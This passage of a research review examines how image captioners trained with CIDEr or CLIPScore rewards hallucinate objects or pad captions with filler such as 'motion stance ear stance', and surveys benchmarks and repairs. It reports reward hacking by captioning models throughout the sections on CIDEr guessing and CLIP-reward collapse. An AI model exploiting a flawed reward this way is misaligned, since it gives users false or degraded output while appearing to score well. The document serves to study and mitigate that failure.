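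| Score | Alone | With (1 − CHAIRs) added | With (1 − CHAIRi) added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.322 |
| METEOR | 0.269 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| SPICE | 0.248 | 0.277 | 0.281 |

The gains are small, but they come from a minority of the images. If none of an image's five captions contains a hallucinated object, adding 1 − CHAIRs gives each caption the same extra point and cannot change the correlation. Given the five captioners' hallucination rates, this should hold for at least about 60% of images. Where only some of the captions contained hallucinated objects, hallucination evidently affected the raters' judgments in a way that CIDEr did not capture.

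We can't tell from these correlations whether people liked TopDown's captions less after CIDEr training. A caption can gain more from better detail than it loses from an extra object, and in Pasunuru and Bansal's video study, people preferred the CIDEr-trained captions on average. Readers may also want different things from a caption. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired people wanted captions to cover more of the image, while others cared more about correctness.

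### Guessing from the words that usually go together

A captioner may hallucinate because it misreads the image or because it relies on a language prior, meaning learned patterns of which words usually follow one another. Rohrbach and colleagues tried to separate these causes with two extra models. One predicted which objects were in the image from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word of the caption from only the words before it. For the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", where there was no fork, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork", which suggests that the error came from the language prior.

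Removing parts of TopDown step by step raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 10.8% in the full version to 14.2% without attention and 25.7% without the features that record where things are in the image. The more a version hallucinated, the more its mistakes tended to resemble the language model's rather than the image model's.

The hallucinated objects fit this explanation. All but one of the captioners hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object, often after "sitting" or "top". Invented sinks often followed "kitchen", and captioners tended to add a laptop to pictures of cats. Captioners also hallucinated more when the test images contained pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. For TopDown, the rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% of captions. One error could also lead to another, so a captioner that hallucinated a dog might then add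 a frisbee.

This experiment varied the captioner's design, not its reward, so it does not show that CIDEr training strengthens the language prior. But CIDEr can reward guessing. Suppose the reference is "a cat is sitting on a chair" and the words have the invented weights from the cat and dog example, with "chair" weighted the same as "bed". The captioner can identify the cat but not what it is sitting on. It can stop at "a cat is sitting" or guess "a cat is sitting on a bed".

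| Phrase length | Stops at "sitting" | Wrongly guesses "bed" |
|---|---|---|
| one word | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| two words | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| three words | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| four words | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| average | 0.66 | 0.76 |

For simplicity, every phrase has the same weight within each of the last three phrase lengths. The wrong guess scores lower than the shorter caption on single words but higher on longer phrases, because "sitting on a" matches the reference whatever comes next. In this example the captioner scores higher overall by naming a piece of furniture, even if it is always wrong, and it scores 1.00 if it guesses "chair". CIDEr-D's length penalty would widen the gap by lowering the shorter caption's score. Real references are more varied and the weights would differ, but the bench that raised a caption's CIDEr from 54 to 87 suggests that the incentive also exists outside this example.

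### Giving the captioner a list of objects

If guessing is the problem, giving a captioner better information about the image should reduce it. In *Let there be a clock on the beach*, Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021) gave the captioner labels for the objects in the image along with its usual visual input. During training, the labels came from human annotators. For testing, Biten and colleagues used labels from an object detector, and then the annotators' labels to see what a perfect detector would achieve.

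The two captioners are UpDown, which has the same design as TopDown-BB, and AoA ("attention on attention"), a newer design based on the transformer. Each table cell gives the figures before and after self-critical training on CIDEr.

| Captioner | Object labels at test time | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | none | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 |
| UpDown | detector | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 |
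| UpDown | human annotators | 112.9 → 125.9 | 4.5 → 3.5 |
| AoA | none | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 |
| AoA | detector | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 |
| AoA | human annotators | 111.4 → 121.3 | 4.4 → 4.3 |

In Biten and colleagues' experiments, UpDown without object labels hallucinated more after CIDEr training, as Rohrbach and colleagues had found. Biten and colleagues did not use beam search, so a wider search cannot be the cause here. With labels, the same reward made UpDown hallucinate slightly less, which makes it hard to blame CIDEr alone. A correct noun raises CIDEr when the references contain it, so a captioner can raise its score by naming objects it has identified, but also by guessing when it hasn't identified them.

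AoA complicates this account because it hallucinated slightly more after CIDEr training even with the detector's labels. The increase disappeared with the annotators' labels, so the detector's mistakes probably contributed. AoA had trained on labels that were always right and may have learned to rely on them too much. But accurate labels did not always prevent an increase. Biten and colleagues also trained versions of AoA on altered captions such as "a fork is playing with a dog", with matching labels, to make it rely less on which objects usually appear together. Given the annotators' labels, the best of these versions hallucinated in 2.7% of captions after cross-entropy training and in 3.7% to 3.9% after CIDEr training.

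Rohrbach and colleagues' results do not fit neatly either. LRCN and FC had the poorest information about the image, yet CIDEr training did not increase their share of hallucinated captions. Perhaps they made so many basic errors that the training could correct some while encouraging others. The safest conclusion is that CIDEr training can increase hallucination, depending on the captioner. Biten and colleagues' summary, that self-critical training makes captioners hallucinate more, is more general than their table supports.

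The labels also cover the same object classes that CHAIR checks, so they give the captioner almost exactly the information the test requires. They would help less with a tool or an animal outside those classes.

One of the paper's examples is similar to that of the cat and the dog. The ordinary captioners called a horse in a picture a dog, while the versions with labels and altered training captions correctly called it a horse. However, the example compares ways of training against hallucination, not a captioner before and after CIDEr training.

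### Larger captioners and unfamiliar photographs

Later captioners were trained on millions of image and text pairs before being trained on MSCOCO. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared several of them with and without self-critical training on CIDEr. All were tested on MSCOCO, and two were also tested on the nocaps photographs least like MSCOCO, using a longer list of 139 object categories.

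| Captioner | Test images | CIDEr | CHAIRs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | MSCOCO | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 |
| VinVL Base | MSCOCO | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 |
| VinVL Large | MSCOCO | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 |
| OFA Large | MSCOCO | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 |
| VinVL Base | nocaps | 83.1 → 87.5 | 21.2 → 32.1 |
| OFA Large | nocaps | 103.2 → 113.1 | 10.2 → 12.4 |

On MSCOCO the changes are all under one point, and OFA Large improved. On unfamiliar photographs both captioners got worse, and the share of VinVL Base's captions with hallucinations rose from about one in five to almost one in three. Its CIDEr also rose on those photographs. A developer who checked only MSCOCO, even with CHAIR, would have had little reason to worry about VinVL Base and would have thought OFA Large had become more reliable.

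The paper includes two pairs of captions that show the change. For a green garbage can with an orange face on it, VinVL Base wrote "A green waste container with a face painted on it" without CIDEr training and "A green waste container with a picture of a dog on it" with CIDEr training. This is the closest published case to a captioner learning from its reward to write "dog" for a cat, although the object here was a painted face. For a dresser with something on top but no mirror, OFA Large went from "A dresser with a bunch of drawers on it" to "A chest of drawers with a mirror on top of it".

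Dai and colleagues think that CIDEr training makes captioners add more details that may be wrong, and that this does most harm when they are uncertain what the image shows. The mirror example fits this explanation well, because the references presumably mention something on top of the dresser, and a caption that guesses at it can match more of their words than one that mentions only the drawers. Two chosen examples cannot show how often this happens, but the rise on nocaps is what one would expect if captioners guessed more after training.

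### Recent captioners trained on CIDEr

Some researchers responded to hallucination by adding to the reward. *Convolutional Auto-encoding of Sentence Topics for Image Paragraph Generation* (2019) notes that captioners trained only on a score for the whole text often hallucinate objects, and adds a coverage reward to CIDEr:

coverage = common objects named in both the generated and the reference paragraph ÷ common objects named in the reference paragraph

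"Common objects" here means the 1,000 objects mentioned most often in the training captions. The added reward goes up when a captioner mentions more of the right objects, but it doesn't go down when the captioner mentions wrong ones. A captioner that listed every plausible object would get the maximum coverage score, and only the CIDEr part of the reward would discourage it.

In 2025, Liang still used CIDEr as the only reward, with GRPO, and reported BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L, CIDEr and SPICE but no measure of hallucination. On Flickr8k, a smaller collection of 8,000 photographs, self-critical training raised CIDEr from 34.2 to 36.6 but lowered SPICE from 10.9 to 10.6 and METEOR from 17.2 to 16.4. GRPO raised all three, to 38.3, 11.1 and 17.5. These gains don't show whether GRPO reduced hallucination, because TopDown had hallucinated more even as its SPICE and METEOR rose. The earlier studies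 don't allow a confident prediction either. Liang's captioner began with a CIDEr of 84.3, lower than any of the five captioners that Rohrbach and colleagues compared before and after CIDEr training, and the two weakest of those five did not hallucinate in more captions afterwards.

CHAIR is still widely used. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images and, like Rohrbach and colleagues, combines the annotators' labels with the reference captions. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) calls it a widely recognised standard but warns that a captioner rewarded only for a low CHAIR score can name fewer objects. Neither paper tests the effect of rewarding CIDEr.

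Other recent work checks for hallucination using reference captions alone. *Adjudicated Captioning* (2026) reports a CIDEr of 117.6 and uses a version of CHAIR that counts a listed object as hallucinated if none of the five references mentions it. The paper acknowledges that its improvement still needs checking against the annotators' labels. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), which trains captioners to write in more detail, found that more detailed captions hallucinated more, but cautions that short MSCOCO references probably inflate the CHAIRi figures. An object that is in the image but not in the references counts as an error, and longer captions mention more such objects. A fair test of GRPO with a CIDEr reward would also need the annotators' labels, particularly if training changed the length of the captions.

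## Testing whether a scorer notices one wrong noun

CHAIR counts a trained captioner's errors. A developer can also test the reward before training by changing one noun in a correct caption to make it false, then checking which version scores higher. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, built a collection of such false captions, known as FOIL, which researchers still use to compare scorers.

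### How FOIL works

Shekhar and colleagues took photographs and captions from MSCOCO and paired 73 object names within its broader groups, so that an animal could replace another animal, or a vehicle another vehicle. A program replaced a noun only if at least two of the photograph's captions used it, which suggested that the object was prominent, and only if the annotators had not marked the replacement object anywhere in the picture. Of the resulting false captions, the program kept those to which a captioner of the time assigned the highest probability. This makes the test more relevant to training, because a captioner is more likely to sample high-probability errors.

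People find the errors easily. When three people judged each of 984 captions as correct or wrong, the majority was right 92.9% of the time. A few of the swaps are debatable. For example, all the judges accepted "A cat laying on a bed next to an opened keyboard", in which "keyboard" had replaced "laptop".

The 2017 models did much worse, and the most accurate one detected only 36% of the false captions. The two best models made more mistakes when the nouns were close in meaning, such as "dog" and "cat". Their accuracy also varied widely between pairs of nouns. Both detected every caption in which "glove" had replaced "racket" but none in which "airplane" had replaced "motorcycle".

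Hessel and colleagues turned this into a test by giving scorers both the true and the false caption. A scorer passes if it gives the true caption the higher score, so guessing would pass 50% of the time. Scorers that need reference captions are given the photograph's other captions, without the one under test. Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024) ran the test on 8,000 photographs in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, which introduced PAC-S++. This scorer works like CLIPScore but uses a CLIP model trained further on MSCOCO, with computer-generated captions and images as extra examples.

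| Score | Compares the caption with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | the image | 87.2% |
| PAC-S++ | the image | 90.2% |
| CIDEr | one reference | 85.7% |
| CIDEr | four references | 94.1% |
| PAC-S++ with references | the image and four references | 94.1% |

With four references, CIDEr does better than either score that uses only the image. Hessel and colleagues found the same on a larger set of 32,000 pairs, although CIDEr's figures were lower there, at 82.5% with one reference and 90.6% with four.

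Newer scorers do better. In their survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) list 90.9% for CLIPScore with a larger CLIP model and 96.8% for FLEUR, which uses a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model. They conclude that modern scorers significantly outperform CIDEr, but they use CIDEr's figure with one reference caption, and much of the gap disappears with four. They also warn that FOIL covers only the simpler kinds of error, while recent captioners distort relationships or invent whole objects.

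### Why CIDEr passes and can still mislead

Much of CIDEr's success comes from how FOIL chooses the noun to replace. At least two of a photograph's captions contain that noun, so after the tested caption is set aside, at least one of the other four still contains it. The true caption gets credit for that match, while the false caption, which is otherwise identical, usually gets no credit for its noun.

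A single reference may not contain the right noun. Neither caption then gets credit for its noun, and CIDEr gives the higher score to the one with the more common noun, since a rare unmatched word lowers the score more. Even with four references, the false caption can still score higher if only one of them contains the right noun and that noun is much rarer than its replacement.

Sarto and colleagues also tested PAC-S++ and CIDEr on a video version of FOIL, with 1,900 pairs of paragraphs and one reference paragraph for each. CIDEr was 77.9% accurate and PAC-S++ was 91.0% accurate. Two people who describe a long video may well mention different things, so the reference is less likely to contain the noun.

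High FOIL accuracy shows that CIDEr usually gives a higher score to the caption with the right noun when the rest of the sentence is the same. But captions sampled during training usually differ in several words at once, and the true one may be worded like "a cat resting indoors", which scored lower than the dog caption in the constructed example.

CLIP similarity also depends on wording. Sahu, Ananthram and McKeown (2025), in *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding*, had a model write captions for MSCOCO photographs at five levels of abstraction, from near-synonyms to metaphors such as "Patience allows a surfer to navigate life's waves with grace". Human judges found at most minor errors in 92.4% of the most abstract captions. OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, scored the original MSCOCO caption above the FOIL caption about 80% of the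 time, but did no better than guessing when one of the most abstract captions replaced the original. Few captioners write like this, so the result exaggerates the problem for ordinary training. But OpenCLIP's accuracy fell step by step as the captions became less literal, so milder rewordings probably reduce it too.

### Picking one caption out of 28

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, built a harder test called OHD-Caps. Each image comes with one correct caption and 27 altered ones, and the scorer has to give the correct caption the highest score. Guessing would succeed 3.6% of the time.

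Of the 27 altered captions, 21 add objects that are not in the image. Liu and colleagues chose three objects at random, three that are common in the whole dataset and three that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Each group gives seven captions, because its three objects can be added one at a time, in pairs or all together. GPT-4 added the objects to the caption. For the other six captions, GPT-4 removed one or two objects or, if the caption did not mention them, altered details such as colours. A caption that only leaves something out may still be true, so a scorer that picks one of these six has not necessarily accepted a false statement.

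In *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, Oh and Hwang (2025) tested CLIPScore on OHD-Caps and proposed a version that also scores each noun separately. The table combines their results with those of Liu and colleagues. "Smaller CLIP" is the model that Hessel and colleagues used for CLIPScore.

| Scorer | MSCOCO | Flickr30k | nocaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CLIPScore, smaller CLIP | 15.2% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
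| CLIPScore, larger CLIP | 22.6% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
| Noun-level CLIPScore, larger CLIP | 62.2% | 62.2% | 46.6% |
| Smaller CLIP trained on altered captions | 80.4% | 85.0% | 82.0% |

The 22.6% score is far below FOIL's 87.2% partly because the correct caption has more rivals to beat. If the 27 comparisons were independent, a scorer that won each one 94.6% of the time would win all 27 only 22.6% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because all the comparisons involve the same correct caption, but it shows how a scorer that is usually right about pairs can fail when it has to choose among many captions. Reinforcement learning also uses the scorer to judge many captions during training, and a single false one with a high score can influence the result.

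The noun-level score averages the CLIPScore of the whole sentence s with the CLIPScores of its N nouns:

F-CLIPScore(s) = [CLIPScore(s) + Σᵢ CLIPScore(nounᵢ)] ÷ (N + 1)

An example with invented numbers shows how averaging in a score for each noun can help. Suppose a true caption of a cat on a bed scores 0.75 as a sentence, while "cat" and "bed" score 0.62 and 0.60 on their own. The average is 0.66. Adding a lamp that isn't there might raise the sentence's score to 0.77, but if "lamp" scores only 0.45, the average drops to 0.61. The noun-level version would then rank the true caption above the one with the lamp, reversing the order given by plain CLIPScore.

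The same arithmetic could cause trouble in training, because any noun that scores below the caption's current average lowers that average, even if the object is in the image. A captioner rewarded this way might therefore learn to name only the most obvious objects. Oh and Hwang did not use the score as a reward, so they did not test this.

Training CLIP on altered captions gave the best results, but those captions were made the same way as the test captions, which probably helped. The extra training also changed the kind of mistake CLIP made, as Oh and Hwang noticed. For a photograph of a woman and two children with a tennis racquet in a street, the original CLIP chose a caption that added a car and a chair. The retrained CLIP avoided those additions but chose "A lady and two dogs in the park playing with a frisbee", which replaces the children with dogs.

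### What CLIP's training teaches it

These mistakes make sense in light of how CLIP learns. Training takes a batch of image and caption pairs and asks the model to match each image with its own caption. For an image v with caption t, the loss is

−log { exp[sim(v, t) ÷ τ] ÷ Σⱼ exp[sim(v, tⱼ) ÷ τ] }

where sim is the cosine between the two vectors, τ is a number that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences, and the sum runs over every caption in the batch, including the right one. A second term does the same in the other direction, matching each caption with its image. The loss is low when the right caption is clearly more similar to the image than the others are.

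Suppose τ is 0.01, the right caption for the cat on the bed has a cosine of 0.30, and 999 captions about buses, pizzas and football have cosines of 0.15. The loss is then only about 0.0003, so the model has almost nothing to learn from this image. If the batch also contained "a dog is sitting on a bed" with a cosine of 0.29, the loss would rise to 0.31, and training would push the two captions apart. But batches rarely contain two captions that differ by only one noun. Liu and colleagues also say that the wrong captions are usually so different from the right one that CLIP can tell them apart without learning the details of the picture.

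This kind of training still teaches CLIP a lot about common objects. Its training pairs came from 500,000 search queries, many of them common words and phrases, so they included many cats and dogs in many settings. The animal is often the best clue to which caption matches a picture. CLIP should therefore usually distinguish a cat from a dog, but have more trouble with two objects that look alike and appear in the same places, because the rest of the scene doesn't indicate which one is present.

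Small objects matter less to CLIP's matching task. If "a cat on a bed" is enough to find the right photograph, detecting a cup on the bedside table adds little. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi, 2023) found that CLIPScore is sensitive to the size of the objects a caption mentions and to how often the caption mentions them. CLIPScore was also poor at detecting subtle errors between captions that share most of their words, and at handling negation.

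Adding a plausible but absent object to a caption can even help CLIP match it to the right image. "Lamp" fits a bedroom much better than a bus or a football match, so a caption with an invented lamp may separate the bedroom from the rest of the batch just as well as a true caption does. CLIP would learn to reject the lamp only if its training data regularly included similar bedrooms with and without one, and captions that reliably mentioned the difference, but web captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

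### False details usually cost something

CLIPScore can still respond to false details. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, took 37 detailed MSCOCO captions that they had checked for errors and had GPT-4o-mini change one detail in each, in three ways. For each caption, they ranked 5,000 photographs by how well they matched it. The correct photograph's average rank worsened from 17 for the true captions to 31 for the altered ones (p = 0.017).

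The false detail made the match worse on average. The average rank does not show how many of the altered captions scored lower, and a few large drops could account for much of the change. A rank of 31 out of 5,000 is still very good, so the altered captions mostly remained recognisable descriptions of the right photograph. Kapur and colleagues warn that false details are most likely to go unnoticed when they happen to help distinguish the image from others.

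In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) use these drops to find the wrong word. Their program repeatedly hides some of the caption's words and parts of the image, then measures how the CLIPScore changes. If the score tends to rise when a word is hidden, that word is probably wrong. The program flags words above a threshold, which they set using examples with known errors to limit false alarms. They report that this simple method is competitive with more specialised ones. Together with the noun-level results, this suggests that CLIP often has the information needed to spot a wrong noun, but that a single score for the whole sentence obscures it.

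### A constructed example: choosing the higher score for 1,000 images

An accuracy of 87.2% can be too low to improve a good captioner. A captioner might name the main object correctly in 950 of 1,000 images. For each image, a program then takes the captioner's caption and a copy with the noun swapped, so that exactly one is true, and keeps the one with the higher CLIPScore.

If CLIPScore ranks 12.8% of these pairs wrongly, as it did on FOIL, the program keeps 128 false captions. The number of errors then rises from 50 to 128, but no image's score falls, because the program replaces a caption only with one that scores higher.

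Suppose also that CLIPScore is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the original caption is correct. The program then corrects about 44 of the 50 original errors and makes about 122 of the 950 correct captions false. The score rises for all of these roughly 166 images, so a developer who looked only at the scores would count every change as an improvement, even though almost three quarters of them made a correct caption false.

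| Scorer | Pairs ranked wrongly | False captions after selection |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 12.8% | 128 |
| PAC-S++ | 9.8% | 98 |
| CIDEr with four references | 5.9% | 59 |
| FLEUR | 3.2% | 32 |

Selection reduces errors only if the scorer's error rate on pairs is lower than the captioner's error rate on images, which is 5% here. The same CLIPScore would help a weaker captioner, cutting its errors from 300 to 128.

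The example assumes that there are no ties and that FOIL's error rates apply to these captions. The captioner's and the scorer's mistakes do not have to be independent. If both confuse the same objects, the program corrects fewer of the original errors and spoils fewer correct captions, but the total is still 128.

Reinforcement learning could give a better or worse result than this selection. A captioner that is confident about the cat will rarely sample the dog caption, so the scorer will rarely reward it. Training also adjusts one set of parameters for all images. If the scorer's mistakes are scattered, the many cat photographs it scores correctly can outweigh the few it gets wrong. If its mistakes are concentrated in a few pairs of nouns, training can repeatedly push the captioner towards the same wrong noun. A developer can check for this before training by calculating the scorer's accuracy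 separately for each pair of nouns.

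## Captioners rewarded for CLIP similarity

Reference captions often cover only the most prominent objects, and a captioner trained on CIDEr gains little by mentioning anything they leave out. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) therefore replaced the reference-based reward with CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image. They wanted captions detailed enough to distinguish one photograph from another.

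They trained their captioner on the MSCOCO training data for 15 epochs with cross-entropy and then for 25 epochs with a reward. The second stage used self-critical training, except that the captions compared with the default caption came from beam search instead of random sampling.

| Reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (cross-entropy only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
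| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore + grammar score | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

The last column gives the share of captions whose own photograph had the highest CLIP similarity among the test photographs. Training on CLIPScore almost doubled this share, raising it above the 29.5% for captions written by people. However, the captioner was also trained to score well with CLIP, so this test isn't an independent check on whether the captions are good.

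The gain in CLIPScore also looks larger than it is because the score multiplies the cosine similarity between image and caption by 2.5. The cosine itself rose only from about 0.30 to 0.34, while CIDEr fell by 90%.

### Why a low CIDEr is not enough

Captions with a CIDEr of 11.2 are not necessarily bad. Extra length lowers the score, and so do details missing from the references, even if they are true. CIDEr-D's length penalty reduces the score of a 20-word caption to about a quarter when it is compared with a 10-word reference.

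Good captions can get very low CIDEr scores for these reasons. When Sarto and colleagues scored one randomly chosen human caption per MSCOCO image, the average CIDEr was 87.6, lower than Cho and colleagues' captioner scored after cross-entropy training alone. Long descriptions from ShareGPT4V, a vision-language model, averaged 0.0.

The ranking of the rewards can also depend on the reference captions. Cho and colleagues collected a test set, FineCapEval, with 1,000 images and five annotators per image. The annotators wrote a detailed caption and listed phrases for the background, the objects and the relations between them. Against these detailed captions, the model trained with the CLIPScore reward scored 13.9 on CIDEr, and the model trained with the CIDEr reward scored 12.8.

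For a photograph of planes at an airport, the CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIPScore-trained captioner began sensibly, with "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area", but ended with "motion position area motionn".

The paper prints seven captions from this captioner, and all seven end in similar filler. A caption about elephants in an enclosure and one about a cyclist beside a train both end with "motion stance ear stance", so the phrase gives no information about either picture.

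CLIP learned to match captions with images, not to judge whether a sentence is well formed. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, note that it largely ignores the order of a caption's words. An extra word can therefore raise the reward by moving the caption's vector slightly closer to the image's, even if the word makes no sense where it stands. CLIPScore has no length penalty to offset this. Cho and colleagues do not report how the captions score without their endings, which would show directly whether the filler raises the reward.

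### Adding a grammar score

Cho and colleagues' repair starts with made-up bad captions. A program damages reference captions by repeating, removing or inserting words, replacing them with random ones, or shuffling their order. A small network then takes CLIP's vector for a caption and learns to estimate the probability g that the caption is an undamaged reference. CLIP's text network trains along with it, on both this task and CLIP's usual matching task, while the image network stays fixed. The new reward is

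reward = CLIPScore + 2 × g

The preprint of *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* instead gives the reward as 2 × CLIPScore + g. In either version, the grammar term g can easily outweigh similarity. It can add up to 2 points in the published version and 1 in the preprint, while training on CLIPScore alone raised that score by only about 0.10.

The grammar score removed most of the filler and raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which is a little odd but readable. One of the references also mentions the wet ground. The captioner kept much of its advantage in finding the right image, at 35.8%. On FineCapEval's detailed captions, CIDEr rose from 13.9 to 19.3, the highest score of the five captioners.

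People also preferred the repaired captions. For each of five questions, ten annotators compared pairs of captions for 50 images.

| Repaired captioner compared with | Question | Repaired preferred | Other preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr reward | overall | 51.0% | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| CIDEr reward | objects | 55.2% | 32.8% | 12.0% |
| cross-entropy only | overall | 49.0% | 41.8% | 9.2% |
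| cross-entropy only | objects | 52.0% | 36.6% | 11.4% |

Overall, the combined reward leads the CIDEr reward by about 255 answers to 154, though all the answers concern the same 50 images. Its lead over cross-entropy training is much smaller. Annotators did not see captions from the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone, so these results support only the combined reward.

The grammar score does not help when a caption names the wrong animal, because the network that computes g does not receive the image. "A dog is sitting on a bed" is grammatical whatever the picture shows. The program that damages captions sometimes replaces words at random, so some damaged captions may be fluent sentences with one wrong noun. Without the image, though, the network cannot learn which noun matches the picture.

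### Training the scorer on the captioner's own bad captions

Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues repeated the CLIPScore experiment with captioners that used three different CLIP image networks. CIDEr fell to between 1.1 and 3.1, and captions averaged between 9 and 12 repeated words, up from about 1.5. The failure was therefore not specific to Cho and colleagues' captioner.

They also tried PAC-S, the predecessor of PAC-S++, as a reward. It did better but still produced padding. One caption describes a woman in a yellow raincoat and then adds "with yellow raincoat in the background". This repetition makes the caption false because it describes a second raincoat that isn't in the picture.

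Their repair, Self-Cap, uses captions like these to train a better scorer. It has three steps:

1. Two captioners, trained with versions of CLIPScore and PAC-S that also use references, each write a caption for every training image.
2. CLIP trains again on real image and caption pairs, with these machine-written captions as extra wrong answers.
3. The retrained CLIP provides the reward for a captioner, in ordinary self-critical training.

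In a batch of N images, each image now has to match its own caption against 3N candidates: the N real captions and two bad ones for each image. For image Iᵢ with real caption Tᵢ, CLIP's usual loss gains a second sum:

−log { exp[sim(Iᵢ, Tᵢ) ÷ τ] ÷ (Σⱼ exp[sim(Iᵢ, Tⱼ) ÷ τ] + Σⱼ exp[sim(Iᵢ, Zⱼ) ÷ τ]) }

where the second sum runs over the 2N bad captions Z. The reverse task, finding the right image for a caption, leaves out the bad captions because they have no right image.

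Every image now comes with two bad captions about the same scene, which was rare in CLIP's original training. CLIP therefore has to learn what makes those captions worse, which is usually the padding. If the bad captions mostly name the right objects, CLIP learns little about wrong nouns.

Using the captioners' real mistakes mattered a great deal. Moratelli and colleagues also tried to imitate those mistakes by repeating, removing, swapping or replacing words in MSCOCO captions.

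| Bad captions used to train the scorer | CIDEr of the resulting captioner |
|---|---|
| artificial only | 41.2 |
| from the CLIPScore captioner only | 57.3 |
| from the PAC-S captioner only | 78.9 |
| from both captioners | 81.4 |
| from both captioners, plus artificial | 60.4 |

Adding the artificial captions to the real ones made the result worse, but artificial captions can work in a different design. Self-Cap reached a CIDEr of 72.0, almost the same as the 71.0 that Cho and colleagues got with their grammar score and the same type of image network. Self-Cap's captions repeated more words (2.7 on average against 1.5), but it needs no separate grammar term.

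### Limiting how far the captioner can move

It is also possible to leave the scorer alone and restrict the training. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization*, do this with a method called DiCO. The captioner writes five captions for an image, and the scorer picks the best one, w. The other four are the losers, l₁ to l₄. The loss is

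−log σ( β log[f(w) ÷ f₀(w)] − β Σᵢ γᵢ log[f(lᵢ) ÷ f₀(lᵢ)] )

where f is the probability that the captioner gives a caption, f₀ is the probability before this stage, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights γᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for captions that score further below the winner.

Training lowers this loss by increasing the winning caption's probability relative to the losers', compared with where they started. Each further increase in that gap lowers the loss by less, which discourages large changes. Moratelli and colleagues also use a reference-based version of the score to decide when to stop training, so training should stop early if the captioner drifts far from human captions.

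The table compares these methods on MSCOCO, using the same type of captioner and image network.

| Training | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Repeated words per caption | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross-entropy only | 112.4 | 0.755 | 1.5 | 24.8% |
| self-critical, CLIPScore | 1.1 | 0.851 | 11.2 | 43.4% |
| self-critical, PAC-S | 40.7 | 0.810 | 5.1 | 50.0% |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 0.800 | 2.6 | 47.1% |
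| DiCO, CLIPScore | 81.7 | 0.825 | – | 46.3% |

DiCO used the same CLIPScore reward as the second row and achieved almost three quarters of the gain in that score, while CIDEr stayed at 81.7 instead of falling to 1.1. The collapse therefore came from combining a flawed reward with unrestrained optimization. DiCO can still reinforce CLIPScore's mistakes, because if CLIPScore ranks a false caption highest among the five, DiCO makes that caption more likely.

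Sarto and colleagues tested PAC-S++ as a reward in self-critical training. The resulting captions scored 36.3 on CIDEr, compared with 1.1 in their own run with CLIPScore, and repeated words fell from 12.2 per caption to 5.1. PAC-S++ agrees with human ratings better than PAC-S on most of their tests, but it was no better as a reward. In a separate paper, training with PAC-S had reached a CIDEr of 40.7 with about the same amount of repetition, though the small difference in CIDEr may mean little across papers. A scorer can therefore improve at judging existing captions without becoming much harder to exploit.

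Adding the reference captions back to the reward helped more. One version of PAC-S++ combines the image score with the caption's similarity to the closest reference. A captioner trained with this reward reached a CIDEr of 109.1, with only 1.8 repeated words per caption, but its captions scored lower on similarity to the image than those of a captioner trained on PAC-S++ alone.

Sarto and colleagues also counted captions that ended on a word such as "a", "on" or "and". The rate was 99.2% with the CLIPScore reward, 0.7% with PAC-S++ and 0.3% with cross-entropy training. It was also high with the CIDEr reward, at 24.7%, with captions such as "A street sign on the side of a." This looks like the fault that Rennie and colleagues fixed in 2016 by counting the end of the sentence as a word.

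### Rewarding likely text

In *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2022) used a CLIP reward to teach the 2019 language model GPT-2 to describe images without any paired captions. Their system, ESPER, leaves GPT-2 unchanged and trains a small network to turn CLIP's image vector into ten vectors that GPT-2 can process like words. The main reward is the CLIP similarity between the image and the generated text.

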